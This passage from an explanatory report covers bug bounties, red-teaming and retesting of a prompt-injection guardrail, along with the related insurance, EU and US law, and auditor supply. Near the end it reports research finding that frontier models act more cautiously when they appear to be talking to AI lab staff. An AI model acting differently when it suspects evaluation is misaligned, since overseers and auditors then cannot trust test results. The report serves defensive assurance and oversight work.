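Anthropic has continued to use both individual testers and specialist organisations. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, thank HackerOne for supporting human testing of the successor system. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research nonprofit FAR.AI also attacked various versions of it. Using several groups gives Anthropic some protection against flaws that any one of them would miss.

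OpenAI moved further from its 2023 position. Its safety bounty, opened in March 2026, pays for reports of agents that attackers can hijack, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. The public programme still excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI instead runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI may also pay for reports of other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

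OpenAI's maximum rewards suggest that it still valued security bugs more than safety flaws. The journalist Tom Quinn reported at the safety programme's launch that it paid up to $7,500, while the top security reward was $100,000. OpenAI had raised the security maximum from $20,000 a year earlier, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. Someone skilled enough to earn either reward would notice the difference, although the two maximums don't cover equally serious flaws.

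### What silence means

Suppose 200 people test Wardgate and nobody reports a particular serious flaw. If the flaw exists and each tester independently has a 1% chance of finding it, the chance that all 200 miss it is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

The 13% is the chance that all 200 testers report nothing if the flaw exists, not the chance that the flaw exists. If the bank initially put the chance of a flaw at 50%, receiving no reports from the 200 testers should lower its estimate to about 12%. This is useful evidence, but it depends on assumptions that often don't hold in real bounties.

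**Effort.** Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 were active. If each person has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that everyone misses it is 1.7% with 405 people and 16% with 183. A vendor that quotes the number of registered hunters can therefore make a lack of reports look far more reassuring than it is. Low rewards also make a lack of reports less reassuring. If poor pay makes people give up early, so that each has a 0.25% chance of finding the flaw, 200 people will all miss it 61% of the time.

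**Shared methods.** Testers read the same guides and use the same AI models to write attacks. If 200 people try only 20 different approaches, they may be only about as effective as 20 independent testers. There would then be an 82% chance that they all miss the flaw, and if they do, the bank's estimate should fall only from 50% to 45%.

**Scope.** Bounty hunters rarely spend time on flaws that earn no reward. If Wardgate's bounty excluded uploaded documents, a lack of reports about instructions hidden in them would not be evidence that the product handles them safely. Someone who found such a flaw by accident might sell it or keep it to themselves.

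In Anthropic's public round, one participant or team out of 339 found a universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 active testers in the invited round had had the same chance of success, there would have been a 58% chance that none of them found one. Basing the calculation on hours of testing instead of the number of people lowers that to about 28%. These estimates are rough because they rest on a single success, and because the questions, prizes and probably the classifiers differed between rounds. Still, the invited round could easily have produced no universal jailbreak even if the system had a weakness like the one found later. The public round would also have produced none if Anthropic had stopped it after five days.

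A vendor can measure how hard its testers are looking by having the evaluator plant a few known flaws in the test build. If testers report four out of five planted flaws, a lack of other reports is much stronger evidence that few flaws of similar difficulty remain. If they report none, the bounty isn't working. The evaluator should choose the planted flaws, because a vendor could choose easy ones. The vendor should pay testers for finding them as it would for any other flaw.

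### AI-generated reports in 2026

A bounty hunter can now use an AI model to write a convincing report in minutes, but the vendor still has to check whether the flaw is real. If each report takes half an hour to check and one in 20 is valid, the vendor spends ten hours checking reports for every real flaw it confirms.

In July, GitHub (2026) restructured its bounty because its queue was growing. It cut public rewards and made its invitation-only programme permanent, with higher pay and faster replies.

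| Severity | Public reward from 27 July 2026 | Invited researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The public programme had previously paid $20,000 to more than $30,000 for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Researchers can qualify for the higher rates with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. People without a good enough record on HackerOne can submit up to four reports while they build one. These rules should reduce the number of low-quality reports, but they also give newcomers less reason to look for flaws, so a lack of reports from GitHub's public programme is now weaker evidence that its products are secure.

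Google went further and, on 1 October, stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its bounty for open-source software, which had paid between $100 and $31,337. The company said that automated reports had risen sharply and "the vast majority" were not valid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google still accepts reports about attacks on the supply chain of those projects, and its other bounties remain open. It plans to redesign the programme and give an update in early 2027. Google had already warned in March about reports of low-impact and imaginary bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

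AI can also find real flaws if someone checks its work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft checked thousands of raw AI findings and narrowed them to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. In an open bounty, the vendor has to do this checking.

OpenAI raised its security rewards in November, when others were cutting theirs. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for critical flaws in its main products and up to $100,000, before bonuses, for exceptional ones. It also pays a multiple of the base reward for reports that reliably demonstrate the flaw, loyalty bonuses to regular contributors, and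 extra for testing new features during short campaigns.

The two companies' policies are more similar than they look, because both now pay more for good reports and to proven researchers. OpenAI can also handle a longer queue of reports because its engineers use OpenAI's models to reproduce flaws and test repairs.

### What a small vendor can afford

Wardgate's vendor has 20 staff and can't compete with these rewards. Triage could cost it even more than the rewards themselves. If an open programme brings in 200 reports a month and each takes half an hour to check, triage will take 100 hours a month, or about 13 working days. With an engineer at £400 a day, that would cost more than £60,000 a year before the vendor pays for a single flaw.

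An invited round before launch is easier to budget for. The vendor could pay 20 testers a fixed £500 each and set aside £15,000 for prizes. With ten days of an engineer's time, the total would be £29,000. The fixed fee pays for effort even from testers who find nothing, and in return the vendor can ask them to record their hours and what they tried. If only 20 testers look and none finds a flaw, that is little evidence that there are none, so their notes may be more useful to the bank than the fact that nobody won a prize.

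After launch, the vendor should at least offer a private address for reports, which costs almost nothing. Piao and colleagues recommend this for companies that have no reporting channel. If some of Wardgate's code is public on GitHub, the vendor can also open a private reporting channel there. Evans (2026) reports in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers are using these channels at record scale, so the vendor will need someone to read the reports even if the channel is free.

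Paying for bypasses may be more affordable than paying for ordinary security bugs, because a computer can check most bypasses. A hunter would submit the attack to a test server, which would run it against a fresh copy of Wardgate and a chatbot with new planted secrets. If no secret came out within 50 tries, the server would reject the report without an engineer having to read it. The many reports of invented flaws would then mainly use the vendor's computing time, which the vendor could limit with a daily quota for each account.

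Real bypasses could still arrive faster than the vendor can pay for them, since AI models are good at finding those too. The vendor should therefore cap the yearly prize fund, publish the balance and announce when the money has run out, because bug hunters will probably stop looking then. If Wardgate claims on its website that the product "has a bug bounty", the findings table should list the scope, the rewards, the number of active testers and the dates when the fund was empty.

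## Retesting after changes, and who requires it

Wardgate's test results began to go out of date before the product went on sale. The evaluator measured the product's detection rate on version 2.4, but the vendor then added a rule in 2.4.1 and nobody repeated the test. The new rule probably helped, but it could have broken something that used to work.

### Why results expire

Vendors retrain detectors, add rules and replace components, and any of these changes can alter the error rates. Small changes can add up even if no single update looks alarming. If twelve monthly updates each lowered Wardgate's detection rate by 0.3 percentage points, the rate would fall from 99.6% to 96%. The evaluator should therefore compare each release with the last fully tested version.

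Some results also change if the bank replaces the model behind its chatbot. When Wardgate blocks an attack before it reaches the model, that result still holds. But nearly all harmless messages reach the model, and Wardgate may flag the new model's answers to them. The adaptive result depends most on the model, because testers reached a goal only when the chatbot revealed a secret, and a model that is easier to trick would reveal more.

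Attackers also learn new methods, which can lower the detection rate even when neither Wardgate nor the chatbot has changed. Suppose someone publishes a trick that Wardgate catches only 40% of the time. If 5% of attacks use it, the overall detection rate drops from 99.6% to 96.6%. If half of all attacks use it, the rate drops to about 70%.

### The smallest useful retest

Repeating every test after every change would be slow and expensive, and most changes don't require it.

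| Change | Smallest useful retest |
| --- | --- |
| New wording or colours in the console | None, if the evaluator can confirm that the rest of the code is the same |
| New default cut-off | Recalculate both error rates from the scores stored in the last test, then repeat the adaptive test |
| Urgent new blocking rule | A quick check with 100 new attacks and 1,000 harmless messages, with fuller tests later |
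| Retrained detector | All the detection tests, with new messages |
| New model behind the chatbot | Resend the stored messages that reached the old model, then repeat the adaptive test |
| Updated document reader or other component | Resend the attacks that exploited it, and some harmless documents |
| New login, permissions or release process | A penetration test of that part |
| New language or type of document | New attacks and harmless messages of that kind |
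| Newly published attack method | 60 varied attacks that use the method |

The quick check can show that an update has caused serious damage, but not that the 99% claim is still true. Suppose the evaluator orders a full test whenever Wardgate misses two or more of the 100 attacks. If the detection rate had fallen to 95%, this rule would trigger a full test about 96% of the time. If it had fallen to 98%, the rule would trigger one only about 60% of the time. If the rate were still 99.6%, the evaluator would order an unnecessary full test about 6% of the time.

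Resending stored attacks takes less work than writing new ones, and it shows exactly which verdicts have changed. But the vendor may have seen those attacks on its servers and trained Wardgate to catch them. Repeating old tests may also not be enough under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and devices. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), European Commission guidance on the Act requires manufacturers to review whether new threats call for new tests, rather than just repeat unchanged ones at fixed intervals. They don't have to repeat tests of anything a modification leaves unaffected.

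### One year of changes

Suppose the evaluator repeats all the tests on version 2.4.2, which goes on sale in January. After each later change, and before the next one, the evaluator runs the retest listed in the last column.

| Month | Change | Single attacks | Harmless messages | Adaptive attacks | Console | Retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 2.4.2 goes on sale | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | None |
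| March | The vendor redesigns the console | Holds | Holds | Holds | Lapses | Penetration test of the console |
| May | The bank replaces the chatbot's model | Mostly holds | Lapses | Lapses | Holds | Messages that reached the old model, and the adaptive test |
| June | A researcher publishes a new attack method | Holds for older methods | Holds | Lapses | Holds | 60 attacks with the new method, then an adaptive test that includes it |
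| August | The vendor retrains the detector | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses | Holds | All three detection tests |
| October | The bank opens the chatbot to Spanish speakers | Holds for English | Holds for English | Holds for English | Holds | The same three tests in Spanish |
| December | Nothing | Holds | Holds | Due for renewal | Due for renewal | A week of adaptive attacks and a yearly penetration test |

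The vendor made two of these changes, the bank made two others, and a researcher with no contract with either caused the one in June. Requiring the vendor to announce its updates would therefore miss more than half of the reasons to retest. The bank also has to tell the evaluator about its own changes, and someone has to watch for new attacks.

The evaluator should also mark each published finding as current or lapsed, with the date. Otherwise a buyer who reads the findings table in September may rely on figures for a detector that the vendor replaced in August.

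### Customers

A customer's best chance to secure retests is before it signs the contract. The bank might ask for these terms:

> The vendor will name the version it runs for the bank and give 15 working days' notice of any change to the detector, its rules or its default cut-off. The bank, or an evaluator it chooses, may test each new version first and publish the results. The vendor will repair critical flaws within 7 days and other serious flaws within 30, or provide a workaround. If the detection rate falls below 97% on the agreed test, or the false-positive rate rises above 2%, the bank may return to the previous version or leave with a refund.

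If attackers start using a new trick, the bank won't want to wait out the three-week notice period for the rule that stops it. The contract could let the vendor release urgent rules after the quick check, as long as fuller tests follow within a month.

Keeping an old version can also be risky. The Cyber Resilience Act's recitals, which Prighter reproduces, would in some circumstances let a vendor provide security updates only for its latest version, so the bank should ask how long the vendor will fix the version named in the contract.

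If Wardgate runs on shared servers, the vendor may be unable to keep a separate version for each customer. It could instead run the new version beside the old one for a month and record what the new one would have blocked. Suppose the old version flags 12,000 of the bank's million messages and the new one flags 15,000. Only 1,000 of the million messages are attacks, so at least 2,000 of the extra 3,000 alarms must be false. This comparison costs very little, but it can't show how many attacks both versions missed.

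Large buyers have more power to demand such terms than small ones. Miles Brundage, founder of AVERI, which promotes independent audits, expects big companies that buy AI models to ask for audits as reassurance about hidden risks (Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). A small firm could ask for the retest results that a larger customer already has.

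### Insurers

Insurers could offer lower premiums for good evidence. Suppose the bank receives 12,000 attacks a year and one in every 100 that get through costs it £50,000. At Wardgate's measured miss rate of about 0.4%, the expected loss is roughly £23,000 a year. But the evaluator's test was also consistent with a miss rate of 1%, which would raise the expected loss to £60,000. Both estimates assume that attackers don't adapt. A cautious insurer would base the premium on the higher estimate, so the bank might save money by paying for a larger test.

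Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers have few past claims to use in pricing losses caused by AI. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for specific AI risks, such as a model performing worse than expected. An insurer needs a baseline measurement to decide whether a product has underperformed, and independent tests could provide one. AIUC already combines testing with insurance for holders of its AIUC-1 certificate.

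Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing policies apply to AI, though some are discussing exclusions, according to Claims Journal. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability insurance. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the market has no clear standard and that policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes over claims. The bank should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers a chatbot that leaks data because a guardrail failed.

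A widely used guardrail also creates a problem for insurers, because one published bypass could affect every customer at once. If an insurer covers 300 firms that all use Wardgate, it can't treat their losses as independent. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are considering exclusions for events in which one AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations. Retesting and repairing guardrails quickly would make such events less likely, so insurers have good reason to require both.

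### Laws that reach sellers of software

The Cyber Resilience Act could apply to Wardgate if the vendor sells it in the EU. According to Orrick, the Act covers software that a customer installs or runs on its own systems, but usually not software that runs remotely. The Act therefore applies if a bank runs Wardgate on its own machines, but probably doesn't if the bank only sends messages to the vendor's servers. If the bank installs a small connector that can't work without the vendor's servers, the Act probably covers those servers too.

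| Date | What begins |
| --- | --- |
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Designation of the outside bodies that assess products under the Act |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The Act's main duties apply |

Manufacturers must now send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about such a flaw or incident and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The reports go to national incident-response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says this duty covers products of any age and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them.

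Prighter also reproduces the Act's first annex, which sets out the vulnerability-handling duties. A manufacturer must keep a machine-readable list of at least the product's top-level software components, repair vulnerabilities without delay, and regularly test and review the product's security. Where technically feasible, it must release security updates separately from new features. Wardgate's evaluator could then retest a small repair without also examining a redesigned detector. Orrick adds that manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

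A "substantial modification" makes the product legally new and requires a new conformity assessment. A software update counts if it changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects whether it meets the Act's requirements. If Wardgate goes on sale in early 2027, the main duties generally won't apply to it unless the vendor substantially modifies it after 11 December 2027. Retraining a detector might or might not count as a substantial modification. Some products that are especially important for cybersecurity may need an outside assessment before sale, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*.

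None of these duties sets a minimum detection rate for a guardrail. It is also unclear whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability under the Act. An exposed administrator's page clearly would count, but if every successful prompt injection did too, the vendor might have to report new ones every week. The Act should make Wardgate harder to break into, but the bank will still need a contract that requires someone to measure how many attacks Wardgate stops.

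### Laws and pledges for frontier developers

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers, but its law won't apply to a company like Wardgate's vendor. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires audits only of developers that have more than $500 million in revenue, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Wilson Sonsini.

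The yearly audits begin in 2028. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, the documents that describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks. The auditor also assesses internal controls and recommends improvements. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report, and must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can. The law doesn't give state officials an explicit right to see the full version. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations.

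SB 315 imposes requirements when a model changes as well as every year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. If the bank's chatbot runs on such a model, the bank could treat the report as a signal to retest Wardgate. DLA Piper considers it an open question whether the published audits will affect companies that build products on the audited developers' models.

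Other American measures deal with the auditors themselves. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, describes two new California laws. One begins work on standards for auditors, and the other sets up a state registry and bars unregistered people from offering or conducting AI audits. The registry could affect firms that test guardrails, depending on how California defines an audit. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors.

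Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the bills has become law.

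The White House has relied on promises instead. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed in September to four layers of control, the third being an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, but they have set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They may therefore hire auditors before writing the standards the auditors will check. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two companies could keep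 the same promise with audits of very different rigour.

### Are there enough good evaluators?

Retesting every guardrail would take a lot of skilled work. The adaptive test in Wardgate's protocol uses six testers for up to 20 working days, or 120 tester-days. Testing each of the 457 companies in Prompt Security's directory that way once a year would take almost 55,000 tester-days, or about 250 people working full time.

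The shortage may be worse for frontier models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Kahn reports that many people with the right skills receive lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the law's 2028 start date leaves roughly a year and a half to build auditing expertise.

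Brundage proposes forming "dream teams" from accounting firms, penetration testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities, so that nobody has to know everything. This seems workable for guardrails, whose evaluators mainly need to know about attacks, statistics and ordinary software security. An evaluator could also run an automated adaptive attack, like the one from Ma and colleagues, on every release and use human testers only for larger changes.

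Governments are also trying to build a market for testers. The UK's 2025 roadmap includes an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a consortium to work on skills and a code of ethics for the profession. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. One lesson, published in 2025, was that organisations shouldn't expect suitable test data to exist already. The bank would face the same problem, because no public test set closely resembles its customers' messages.

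More evaluators won't help much if their methods are out of date. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. In August, researchers at Transluce found that frontier models behave differently depending on who they seem to be talking to. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered people presented as AI laboratory staff more cautiously. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field".

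Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. Steinhardt replies that random samples of real conversations can't reveal new problems before they happen. The bank could have the evaluator attack Wardgate from accounts that look like those of ordinary customers, and also have staff review a random sample of the messages that Wardgate allowed. Only about one message in 1,000 is an attack, so the sample would rarely contain one, but it would show whether customers' real messages still resemble those in the test.
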